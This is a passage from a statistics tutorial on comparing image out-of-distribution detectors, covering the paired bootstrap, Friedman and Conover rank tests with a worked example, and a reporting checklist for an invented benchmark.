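A finite test set adds a further source of error. Two detectors tested on the same images tend to find the same images difficult, so their sampling errors partly cancel when their accuracies are compared. If each accuracy has a standard error of 0.02 and the sampling errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.013, compared with 0.028 for detectors tested on separate images. A lead of 0.03 is therefore convincing if both detectors were tested on the same images, but weak evidence otherwise.

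The paired bootstrap estimates this uncertainty without a formula:

1. Draw a new test set of the original size at random from the old one, with replacement. Draw whole photographs, so that all altered versions of a photograph come along together.
2. Compute both detectors' results on this new set and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat the process 2,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

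If the range excludes zero, the lead is probably not due to chance in which images were in the test. The method does not measure variation between training runs, so it complements repeated training.

### Ranks over several OOD sets

A comparison across many OOD sets has to combine results of very different difficulty. Rank tests do this by using only the order of the detectors on each set. Here are invented AUROCs for three detectors on four sets, with ranks in brackets:

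| OOD set | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 0.92 (1) | 0.90 (2) | 0.81 (3) |
| Digits | 0.97 (1) | 0.95 (2) | 0.88 (3) |
| Blur | 0.74 (2) | 0.78 (1) | 0.70 (3) |
| Noise | 0.80 (1) | 0.77 (2) | 0.72 (3) |
| Sum of ranks | 5 | 7 | 12 |

The Friedman test asks whether the rank sums differ more than chance would explain. With n sets, k detectors and rank sums Rⱼ, its statistic is

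Q = 12 / (nk(k + 1)) × Σⱼ Rⱼ² − 3n(k + 1).

Here the squared rank sums add up to 25 + 49 + 144 = 218, so Q = 54.5 − 48 = 6.5. If every order of the detectors were equally likely on each set, Q would be at least this large 4.2% of the time, so the detectors differ at the usual 5% level.

Conover's test then compares them in pairs. Two rank sums differ significantly if the gap between them exceeds

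t × √(2(nS − Σⱼ Rⱼ²) / ((n − 1)(k − 1))),

where S is the sum of all the squared individual ranks, here 56, and t is the critical value of Student's t distribution with (n − 1)(k − 1) degrees of freedom, here 2.45. The threshold is 3.5. C trails A by 7 and B by 5, so it is significantly worse than both. A and B are only 2 apart, so four sets are not enough to choose between them.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use these two tests to report groups of detectors in which no pair differs significantly, instead of a single winner. Groups can overlap, because detector B might not differ significantly from A or C even though A and C differ from each other. They did not correct the reported groups for the number of pairs tested. When they applied a correction, every leading group kept its members but could gain new ones, so a detector missing from a group may still be as good as those in it.

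These tests require independent blocks, but it is easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a researcher ranks A, B and C by a second metric, gets the same order on every set and enters the results as four more blocks. The gap between A and B doubles to 4, the threshold rises only to 3.97, and A now appears significantly better than B, even though there is no new data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier define their blocks partly by metric, so their tests may have this problem. Treating several training seeds on one OOD set as separate blocks has a similar effect.

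Ranks also ignore the size of a difference. C would have the same rank sum even if it trailed by only 0.001 on every set, so the AUROCs should be reported with the ranks.

### A reporting checklist

The example entries below describe an invented benchmark. The entry for splits also covers whole datasets held back to expose dataset fingerprints.

| Item | What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
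| Classes | every possible answer, and whether ID is one | ID, FGSM, flip, occlusion, butterflies, digits |
| Family sizes | images per class in each split | 600 training, 200 validation, 200 test |
| Chance level | accuracy of guessing, and the shuffled-label average for clustering | 0.167 for the probe, 0.20 for k-means |
| Scaling | the transformation, and the images behind its means and standard deviations | z-scores from the training split, all six classes |
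| Splits | how versions of a photograph stay together, and any datasets held back | by source photograph; a second insect collection held back |
| Dimension | numbers per image for each detector | 60 for every detector, after PCA |
| Backbone | architecture, training data and recipe, input size, ID accuracy at that size | ResNet-50 retrained at 64 × 64, 68% accurate |
| Tuning data | the images behind each setting, and the origin of any defaults | ID validation images; ReAct cap from an earlier search on new classes |
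| Cost | passes through each network, measured time and hardware | 10 diffusion passes, 20 ms per image on one named GPU |
| Seeds | number of backbones and of probes on each, with both standard deviations | 5 backbones, 3 probes each; 0.03 and 0.01 |
| Per-family results | AUROC and share named correctly for each family, and a confusion matrix | worst family: flip, AUROC 0.52, 41% named correctly |
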